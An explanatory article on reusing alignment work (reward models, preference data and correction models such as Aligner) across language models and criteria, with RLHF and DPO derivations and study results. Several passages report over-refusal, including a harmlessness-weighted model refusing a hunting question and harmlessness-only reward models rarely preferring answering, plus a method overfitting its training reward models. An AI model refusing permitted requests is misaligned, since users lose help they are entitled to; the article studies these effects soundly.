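# Reusing alignment work across language models and human criteria

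## How a language model is aligned to several criteria

Aligning a language model means training it so that its answers match what people want. People want answers to meet several criteria at once, namely that they are helpful, harmless and honest. Developers usually repeat this training for every new model, and often again when they add a criterion or change how much one counts. Reusing alignment work means taking a product of earlier training, such as a dataset, a scoring model or a set of changes to a model's weights, and applying it to another model (the receiving model) or to another criterion. What developers can reuse depends on how the training works.

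### From predicting text to answering well

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The numbers that determine these probabilities are called weights. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives the example of a base model that may follow "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capital of Germany.

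Fine-tuning is any further training that adjusts an existing model's weights. It usually begins with imitation, in which developers show the model prompts with good answers and it learns to produce similar ones. According to Lambert, this step took on the order of 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard. Someone has to write the good answers, though, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better.

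Such judgements make up preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected a well-known set at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. Those working on helpfulness asked for assistance and picked the better reply. Those working on harmlessness tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. This gave one dataset per criterion, and researchers still train on both. Language models now do much of this labelling, according to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build alignment data.

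To turn comparisons into scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b is

Pr(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, and the answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being preferred when the gap is one point and 88% when it is two. A reward model is a network that learns to estimate r from preference data. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer people chose. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the other,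 and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

### The objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a teacher. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then the loop repeats. The scores alone would make a poor target. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and that a language model free to chase the score can drift away from them, or collapse into a few high-scoring replies. The objective therefore has two terms:

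maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is computed by sampling answers from the new model, dividing the probability the new model gives each answer by the probability the starting model gives it, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes this distance. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting model, which leaves it less room to increase the reward.

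This problem has an exact solution, which much of the work on reuse relies on:

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer to it. The starting model writes y with probability P(y | x), and the ideal aligned model writes it with probability Q(y | x). The reward r(x, y) is the answer's score, and the exponential function exp turns any score into a positive multiplier. Z(x) is the sum of P(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. An answer's aligned probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r(x, y) / β).

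Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model writes a poor one, with reward 0, 80% of the time and a good one, with reward 2, 20% of the time. With β = 1, the factor exp(r / β) multiplies the good answer's probability by about 7.4, which brings it to 65% after rescaling. With β = 0.5 it rises to 93%, and with β = 4 only to 29%. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero whatever its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. The factor exp(r / β) does not depend on the starting model, so on paper it could also multiply the probabilities of a different one.

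In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because the number of possible answers is astronomically large. RLHF approaches the solution by trial and error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets there by algebra. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(Q(y | x) / P(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x), which is the same for both answers, cancels out. The quantity D = log(Q(a)/P(a)) − log(Q(b)/P(b)) measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer a than that of the rejected answer b. The loss on a pair is −log σ(βD), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. DPO therefore trains the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model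 and without generating new answers during training.

That saving has a drawback. RLHF learns from on-policy data, meaning answers the model has just written during training. DPO in its basic form uses a fixed set of answers, often off-policy data from other models, and Song notes that the model may then train on answers it would rarely give. Both methods are still used as parts of longer training recipes. In the September 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Several developers now train specialist models (nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra) and merge their skills into one final model.

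### Several criteria at once

With several criteria, a single reward becomes a list of rewards, one for each: r₁ for helpfulness, r₂ for harmlessness, and so on. This list is the reward vector. Preference weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to one, state how much each criterion counts. (They have nothing to do with the weights inside the network.) The usual approach, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set it out, replaces the single reward with the weighted sum, and the solution keeps its form:

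Q(y | x) = P(y | x) × exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / β) / Z(x)

Every set of preference weights therefore defines a different ideal model. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) asked a model that takes the weights as part of its prompt which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk and others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

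Helpfulness and harmlessness agree on most everyday questions. They conflict when the information a user asks for is itself dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (2023), whose annotators ranked replies separately on each criterion, gives the example of a user asking how to become a serial killer. The fuller, better organised reply ranks higher on helpfulness, while the refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. The conflict also affects innocent requests, because a model can avoid all harm by refusing everything.

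Bai and colleagues measured the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022. Reward models trained mainly on one of their two datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on both could handle both, and larger ones did so better. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used the same data to study 54 small reward models, some trained on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. In a test where the right choice was to answer a question rather than refuse it, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly about 6% of the time. Mixed training did not reliably combine the strengths of the two. On a set of trick comparisons, the harmlessness-only models were right in 74% of cases, the helpfulness-only models in 23% and the mixed models in 21%.

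The same study reports retention, which is the share of items judged correctly by at least one single-criterion model that the mixed model also judged correctly. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. These figures probably overstate the loss. When two single-criterion models disagree, at least one of them will be right on most items, so even a mixed model as good as the better of the two would score well below 1. The networks were also small (versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2), and Bai and colleagues had found that the criteria conflict less in larger models. The conflict is well established, but it is less clear how much a large reward model loses by learning both criteria.

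When criteria conflict, no single model is best on all of them. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs that no model dominates, so moving along it improves one criterion only by worsening another. Suppose four models have the following scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order: A (8, 2), B (6, 5), C (3, 7) and D (5, 4). B dominates D because it scores higher on both. None of the four dominates A, B or C, so these three are the best approximation to the front that the four models provide.

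Hypervolume condenses a front into one number. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines it as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two criteria, it is an area. Using (0, 0) as the reference point, A covers a rectangle of 8 × 2 = 16. B adds the part of its rectangle that lies above A's, 6 × 3 = 18, and C adds 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 40. D adds nothing. If better training moved B to (7, 6), the total would rise to 47. The total also depends on the reference point. Measured from (1, 1), the original front has a hypervolume of 26. Hypervolumes from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same scores and the same reference point.

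### Standard ways to train for several criteria

RLHF on a weighted sum of rewards, called MORLHF, is the method closest to ordinary RLHF. Developers train one reward model per criterion, fix a weight for each, and run the usual loop with the weighted sum as the reward. If every weight is positive and training finds the true optimum, the resulting model lies on the Pareto front. Each run produces only one trade-off between the criteria, so a different trade-off requires a new run. Lee and colleagues used eleven runs to trace the front for two criteria, raising the weight on the first from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They also cite an older result from optimisation theory that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced trade-offs, so a coarse grid of weights may leave gaps in the front.

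Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, avoids reinforcement learning. It takes preference data for one criterion and reward models for all the others. If the preference data is for helpfulness and the only other criterion is harmlessness, the loss on a pair is −log σ((βD − w₂ × (r₂(a) − r₂(b))) / w₁), which is the DPO loss with a correction for harmlessness. Training with this loss moves the model toward βD = w₁ × (helpfulness gap) + w₂ × (harmlessness gap). If the preferred answer is one point more helpful and three points less harmless than the other, and both weights are 0.5, the target for βD is −1, so training lowers the preferred answer's odds. Developers can train the extra reward models once, or download them, and reuse them for every set of weights, but the language model needs a new training run for each set.

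Fine-tuning with target scores in the prompt lets one model serve all weightings of the criteria, because users can choose the trade-off when they use the model rather than having it fixed in training. In *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), reward models score every answer in a dataset on every criterion. The developers add those scores to the prompt, after the question, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the answer, so that it learns what an answer with given scores looks like. Because few answers in ordinary data score high on everything, the model also writes new answers to prompts with ambitious targets, and the developers add the best of these to the training data. The method then converts a user's preference weights into target scores. With n criteria, any criterion whose weight is at least 1/n gets the highest score found in the data, and a lower weight gets a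 proportionally lower target. For two criteria weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the targets are the maximum for the first and a point 40% of the way up the range for the second. When Lee and colleagues re-scored the outputs with reward models that had not been used in training, the method's results fell sharply, which suggests that it had fitted the original reward models more than the criteria they were meant to measure.

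### How many training runs

Suppose a developer wants to align five language models to four criteria and offer ten sets of preference weights. The criteria could be instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, as in the public preference dataset UltraFeedback. According to Yang and colleagues, weighted-sum RLHF and multi-objective DPO each need one training run per set of weights for a single model, while putting target scores in the prompt needs one run in total. The table applies these counts to five models, assuming that all five can share the same reward models and that a fifth criterion would bring ten new sets of weights.

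| Method | Runs on the language models | Reward models to train once | Further runs for a sixth model | Further runs for a fifth criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on a weighted sum | 50 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
| Multi-objective DPO | 50 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| Target scores in the prompt | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A fifth criterion would also need its own reward model. The runs differ in length and in how much computing they need, so the ratio of 50 to 5 doesn't measure the difference in total computing. Putting target scores in the prompt removes the factor of ten for the preference weights but leaves the factor of five for the models. In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute the remaining factor to the fact that all these methods change the receiving model's own weights, so developers must repeat the process for every model they add.

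## The view that each model must be aligned anew

This view holds that developers repeat alignment training for every model, and that they have to, because earlier work would not align a new model as well. Researchers who propose reuse accept that developers repeat the training but deny that they must. *MetaAligner*, for instance, proposes a separate correction model to avoid the repetition. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about training data in *InCo-DPO*. They observe that current research relies mostly on answers from the model being trained, and argue that this neglects better answers from other models.

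The fact that developers repeat alignment training for each model is weak evidence that they need to. They might do it out of habit, or because it costs little compared with pretraining. They also repeat less of the work than the claim suggests, since new training runs often reuse existing components, such as reward models and datasets. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) describes choosing a public reward model as an ordinary alternative to training one, and several research groups train unrelated models on the same dataset, UltraFeedback.

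To show that each model must be aligned anew, one has to explain why earlier alignment work loses its value on a new model. In theory it keeps its value, because the factor exp(r / β) does not depend on the starting model. But real training only approximates this ideal, and how closely it does so can depend on the model. The best evidence for this dependence concerns reward models and preference data.

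### Reward models from another lineage

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model used in RLHF should come from the same lineage as the model it trains. The paper mainly presents a benchmark of 1,865 prompts that test reward models on factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. On most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones. The researchers then checked whether a high score on the benchmark predicts success in training.

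For this they trained the same receiving model separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The receiving model was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B to imitate good answers. Fourteen of the reward models started from Tulu models, and three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model. The preference data came from two collections, Tulu and Skywork. Before PPO, the receiving model averaged 54.1 points on nine tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions.

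| Reward model started from | Preference data | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Receiving model after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu, alone or with Skywork | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu, alone or with Skywork | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

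The reward models with the highest benchmark scores were among the worst for training. In the closest comparison, the data and settings were the same and only the starting model differed. The Tulu-based reward model raised the receiving model's score by 6.3 points. The two Llama-based ones raised it by 0.4 and 1.7 points, so changing the lineage removed nearly all of the gain in one case and about three quarters in the other. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker KL penalty. One reward model trained on flipped labels did as well as the best Llama-based one.

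The study covers only one receiving model and three reward models from outside its lineage. PPO is hard to set up when the reward model and the receiving model split text into tokens differently, so the researchers left out such pairs. Both lineages therefore come from the same base model. The drop is more surprising because it occurred despite this shared base, but the study does not show how a reward model from an unrelated family would do. It also does not include the reverse test, in which both sets of reward models would train a Llama Instruct model. If lineage is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should do better in that test than the Tulu-based ones.

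In an appendix, Malik and colleagues report a bias that might help explain the drop in PPO, though they did not test whether it does. They had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each group of reward models slightly favoured answers from the model it had started from.

### Why a reward model can suit one model and not another

Razin and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the same reward model can train one language model quickly and another slowly. In reinforcement learning, the further an answer's score is above or below the average score of the language model's answers, the more training raises or lowers that answer's probability. If the reward model gives almost the same score to every answer the language model is likely to write, training changes the language model very little.

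Reward variance measures how well the scores separate these answers:

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − average reward)²

Both averages are over the receiving model's answers to the prompt x, so the variance depends on both that model and the reward model. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have a variance close to zero.

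The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights. A small gradient at the start would do little harm if it soon grew. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives, which control how fast the gradient can grow, are small as well. The weights therefore move slowly for a long time, and the time needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount is at least

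C / (reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance is an average over the training prompts. C depends on the chosen amount, the maximum length of the answers, the strength of the KL penalty and how much the network's outputs change when its weights change. With C fixed, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for any measure of reward, including the true quality that the reward model is meant to estimate.

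Two equally good models can improve at different speeds when trained with the same reward model. As a toy example, suppose a question has a good answer that can be written as a list or as a paragraph, and also a poor answer. The reward model scores the list 1, the paragraph 0.1 and the poor answer 0, so it ranks both good versions above the poor one. Model A writes the list half the time, Model B writes the paragraph half the time, and both otherwise give the poor answer. The reward variance is 0.25 for A and 0.0025 for B. If training adjusts one number for each answer and applies no KL penalty, B takes ten times as long as A to reach any given share of good answers.

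With a KL penalty, B also ends up worse than A. According to the formula for the ideal aligned model, at β = 0.5 A gives the good answer 88% of the time and B only 55%, however long training lasts. Swapping the reward model's scores for list and paragraph would favour B in the same way.

Razin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for models of equal initial quality. They construct two reward models and two groups of language models. Each reward model trains a different group quickly and the other group arbitrarily slowly. The proof assumes exact gradients and simplified language models with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Only experiments can show how common or how large the reversals are.

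Multiplying all rewards by ten solves B's problem in the toy case. But real training estimates the gradient from a small sample of answers, and larger rewards also amplify the noise in that estimate. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that scaling the rewards did not change the pattern of their results.

Their main experiments first kept the language model fixed. They trained five reward models for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and varied how much of the preference data consisted of Pythia's own answers. Reward variance was 0.31 when the data included none of Pythia's answers and 0.63 when it included only those. They also tested a perfectly accurate reward model with deliberately low variance, and it improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones did. Variance reliably predicted how fast the training reward rose, but it predicted gains in true quality much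 less well. They estimated true quality with another public reward model, ArmoRM. The correlation between reward variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83 after one round of training, but only between 0.26 and 0.41 in four further analyses with the smaller Pythia-1B.

The researchers then tested reuse directly by training six language models with each of four public reward models. The reward models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the language models had about 1 to 3 billion. The table gives the gain in true quality, again measured by ArmoRM. "Fine-tuned" marks the models that the researchers themselves had first trained on UltraFeedback answers.

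| Receiving model | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.108 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.101 | 0.105 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.140 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.248 |
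| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

Each of the three smallest models had a different best reward model, as the theory allows. RM-Tulu-V2-8B came first for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and last for the Instruct version. But with GRPO, another form of reinforcement learning, the four reward models were about equal on the fine-tuned model. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first for all three larger models, although its lead on the Instruct model in that group was within the margin of error.

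These results suggest that the match between a reward model and the receiving model matters, but not that each model must be aligned anew. All 24 pairings improved the receiving model, though none of the reward models had been made for it. The best reward model for Pythia-2.8B was based on Llama, so shared lineage is not always required. A poor match can lose much of the possible gain (on Pythia-1B, the worst reward model achieved about 60% of what the best did). The near-total loss in the Tulu experiment may be specific to that pair of lineages or to PPO, and no experiment has yet separated these explanations.

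### Preference data from other models

The same question arises for preference data. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, suggests that a model has to learn from its own answers. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained with DPO on its own answers, but the same training on answers from another model, aya-3B, gained it at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the answers, not their quality. But aya-3B has a third as many parameters as EuroLLM-9B, so the comparison is weak evidence about answers from a better model.

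Wang and colleagues compared training a model on its own answers with training it on answers from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For each prompt, taken from UltraFeedback, they collected five answers and used ArmoRM to pick the best and the worst as a training pair. They then measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.6% to 48.1% with its own answers and to 46.9% with Qwen's. Gemma-2-9B-it rose from 47.9% to 68.4% with its own and to 65.8% with Qwen's. Qwen's answers therefore produced about 95% of the gain that Llama got from its own answers, and about 87% for Gemma. For a Mistral model with little earlier fine-tuning, Qwen's answers worked clearly better than the model's own.

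The choice of source model matters a great deal, and a large model is not always a good source. When Wang and colleagues took the answers for Gemma from Athene-70B, another large model, the win rate reached only 57.2%.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM*, found that whether a model gains more from its own answers or borrowed ones also depends on how far its training has come. The borrowed data were the original UltraFeedback answers, which come from a mixture of models. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from the borrowed ones. Zephyr-7B, which had so far learned only by imitation, gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from the borrowed ones. The small model Phi-2 lost 1.6 points with its own answers and barely changed with the borrowed ones. After a first round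 on borrowed data, Zephyr, like Llama, gained more from its own answers, with a second round adding 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 from the borrowed ones.

Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment has two stages. Early on, a model rarely writes a good answer, so it benefits from varied examples of what people prefer. Later, it can write good answers and benefits more from choosing among high-quality ones. To separate the effects of variety and quality, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than those in UltraFeedback but less varied. The Llama answers added 5.4 points in the early stage, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback, and 8.6 points in the later stage, compared with 3.0.

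The study determines the stage by having a preference model compare two of the receiving model's answers to each prompt with two from the borrowed dataset, in all four pairings. If the borrowed answers win more often overall, the developer should train on them, and otherwise on the model's own. The test predicted the better data in most cases. It failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own answers, when the test favored the model's own answers again although borrowed data worked better. The result also depends on the dataset, so the same model can count as early with one dataset and late with another.

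Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, explain why good borrowed answers help a weak model. Let W(y | x) be the probability of an answer among the preferred answers in the data, and L(y | x) its probability among the rejected ones. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

Q(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × (W(y | x) / L(y | x))^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and P is the starting model as before. If β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model, L equals P and the formula reduces to Q = W. Training at its best makes the model write like the preferred answers, so their quality sets the limit. In experiments, Pan and colleagues found that better preferred answers consistently improved the result, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. When a weak model supplies both answers, its own best attempts set a low limit.

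The formula describes the end point but not how hard it is to reach. Wang and colleagues scored how natural an answer is for the receiving model, using the probability that model gives to each token. The score is close to 1 for the model's own answers and at most about 0.6 for Qwen's. Qwen's answers had higher rewards, yet Llama and Gemma did slightly better with their own, so the better quality of Qwen's answers did not fully make up for their being less natural to the receiving models.

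Wang and colleagues mixed the two sources by having Qwen write the first two to eight tokens of each answer and the receiving model write the rest. In one case, the receiving model refused to describe a specific event when answering on its own, but described one when the answer began "A few years ago". Training on these answers gave Llama a win rate of 50.6% and Gemma 71.9%, both higher than with either source alone.

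Across these studies, borrowed data works best when it is better than what the receiving model can write but not too different from how it writes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained a third as much from UltraFeedback's answers as from its own, and 95% as much from Qwen's, although the two studies also used different models to judge the pairs. The evidence is limited to receiving models with at most 9 billion parameters and is mostly about general helpfulness. Wang and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback does not cover safety, so their results do not show whether a model can learn from another model's answers when to refuse.

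### Picking answers and reusing the recipe

Reward models carry over much better when they only choose among finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, while the weights of both stay the same. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in this way on 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The benchmark score predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. The three Llama-based reward models that had failed in PPO were now the best of the 17, with averages of 54.7 to 56.4, while the nine good Tulu-based ones reached 48.0 to 53.8. (These averages cover a different set of tests from the PPO scores.)

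This is because picking an answer depends only on the order of the scores. In the toy case, the small gap between 0.1 and 0 is enough to choose the paragraph over the poor answer. If each model writes four answers, both A and B return a good one 94% of the time. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N whichever language model it is used with. But the method cannot return a good answer that the model never writes, and the model has to write N answers for every question.

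Picking answers can also be part of training. Wang and colleagues trained Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on their own answers, using the same reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the answer pairs for all three. The three models belong to separate families, so at least two of them were from a different family than ArmoRM. It still helped raise Gemma's win rate by 20 points.

For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the recipe of a good reward model rather than the trained model. The developer would use the same preference data and training settings to train a new reward model from the receiving model's lineage. This can work without new labels. In the closest comparison, the Tulu-based reward model recovered the missing gain with the same data as its Llama-based counterparts. The data still has to suit the task, as the weaker results with Skywork data alone suggest.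 Other proposals, such as reward models that take written criteria as input or training on differences between weak models' answers, also reuse the source of the judgements and retrain the receiving model.

This advice increases the training needed to cover many language models. A developer with four criteria and five language models could train four reward models if the language models could share them. If the five come from different lineages and each needs its own set, the developer has to train 20 reward models on the same four sets of labels.

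## The view that a separate model can correct any model's answers

A correction model rewrites another model's answer so that it meets stated criteria better. Researchers who favour this approach hold that a developer can train such a model once and use it with many receiving models. The receiving model answers the question, and the correction model reads both and writes the version that the user sees. The receiving model is not trained, so a poorly matched reward model or borrowed preference data cannot make it worse. The correction model also needs only text, so developers can use it with models whose weights they cannot access, such as GPT-4.

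The argument depends on the premise that correcting an answer is easier than writing one. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) reason in *Aligner* that a correction model can build on the existing answer and only has to learn what people would want changed. A small model should then be able to correct the answers of a much larger one. This is more plausible for some faults than for others. A small model may notice an insult or a missing warning in an answer it could not have written, but to fix a wrong calculation it has to work out the right one.

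### How Aligner learns to correct

Ji and colleagues gathered about 27,000 questions and had open models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and kept any answer that already met them. Crowdworkers wrote about 27% of the corrections in two steps, first making the answer harmless and then making it helpful as well. The resulting training set has 50,000 examples, each with a question x, an original answer o and a corrected answer c. The loss on an example is

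−log C(c | x, o)

where C(c | x, o) is the probability that the correction model gives to the corrected answer after reading the question and the original. This is ordinary training by imitation with the original answer added to the prompt.

Ji and colleagues derive the loss from the behaviour of the two models together. If the receiving model writes o with probability P(o | x), the pair produces c with a probability of at least C(c | x, o) × P(o | x), because other originals could also lead to c. Taking negative logarithms gives

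−log(probability that the pair produces c) ≤ −log C(c | x, o) − log P(o | x)

The last term does not depend on the correction model's weights, so training can leave out both that term and the receiving model. The rest is an upper limit on the pair's loss, up to a constant. But this limit is very loose, because any one long answer has a tiny probability P(o | x). It also applies only to the original answers in the training data. The derivation therefore cannot show that a correction model will work on answers from a new receiving model.

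Ji and colleagues first train the correction model to copy the original answer, and then train it on corrections. The model therefore starts by leaving answers unchanged and then learns when to change them. They tried this warm-up with 2% to 50% of the data and found that it improved the final results, but they could not give a rule for how much data to use.

Ji and colleagues compared the trained model's activations (the numbers a network computes internally) when it copied and when it corrected, and extracted the direction in which they differed. Adding more of this direction made the model edit more, and subtracting it made the model copy. The amount of editing changed almost linearly with the amount of the direction added, which suggests that the model represents how much to correct, rather than only whether to correct.

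### Aligner on eleven receiving models

Ji and colleagues trained versions of Aligner with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each to answers from eleven models. GPT-4 compared every corrected answer with the original, and human annotators checked its verdicts. The score is

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

The table gives the scores of the 7B version. If there are no ties, a score of +20% means the corrected answer won 60 of 100 comparisons. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA contain prompts that invite harmful answers, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong.

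| Receiving model | Empathy | Dialogue summaries | Helpful, BeaverTails | Helpful, HarmfulQA | Harmless, BeaverTails | Harmless, HarmfulQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27.7 | 6.2 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 28.0 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 | 90.4 | 10.4 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 30.3 | 42.1 | 2.0 |
| Beaver-7B | 98.3 | 83.5 | 21.9 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
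| Alpaca-7B | 99.4 | 78.7 | 34.9 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 70.7 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 95.4 | 73.6 | 26.4 | 12.0 | 15.9 | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 94.0 | 49.5 | 37.6 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 18.9 | 2.7 |
| Vicuna-33B | 89.3 | 58.5 | 51.0 | −1.0 | 55.9 | 33.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 95.6 | 98.8 | 19.9 | −5.7 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 96.6 | 70.8 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 28.6 | 1.7 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 95.0 | 70.1 | 5.2 | −6.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
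| Mean | 82.5 | 55.2 | 27.6 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 4.0 |

Ji and colleagues report average gains of 68.9% in helpfulness and 23.8% in harmlessness in their abstract. The helpfulness figure matches the mean of the empathy and dialogue-summary columns. The two helpfulness columns on safety prompts average only 21.9%, the figure given in the body of the paper. The empathy gains may be so large partly because the researchers drew 4,300 training prompts from the same collection as the test prompts.

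On HarmfulQA, the 7B correction model made answers from Llama2-70B-Chat, Llama2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-33B less helpful. The 2B and 13B versions made all three models' answers more helpful, so the size of the correction model does not explain the losses. All three versions slightly lowered GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, but the largest drop, 1.2%, was only about ten of the 817 questions. Harmlessness improved most where there was most to correct. Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, gained 47.0% and 70.7%, while Llama2-70B-Chat, which was already cautious, gained 2.4% and 4.1%.

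GPT-4 wrote some of the corrections that Aligner learned from and also judged the results, so it may have favoured its own style. A blind comparison with human judges makes this less worrying. When the 2B version corrected GPT-4's answers, human judges measured a harmlessness gain of 25.4%, compared with 29.2% for GPT-4 as judge. On Llama2-70B-Chat, the human judges saw a slightly larger helpfulness gain than GPT-4 did. It is harder to rule out that length explains some of the gains, because people may also prefer fuller answers. Claude 2, which had the largest helpfulness gains on safety prompts, gave very short answers, and correction more than tripled their length. But correction shortened the Llama 2 answers by about a quarter, and most of their scores still rose. The 2B version also raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 55.0% to 58.3%.

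Eight of the eleven models helped produce the training data, so they are a weaker test of reuse than the other three. Six wrote original answers, and GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat wrote corrections. The other three, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Beaver-7B, improved on all four safety columns, although GPT-3.5 gained less than 10% on each.

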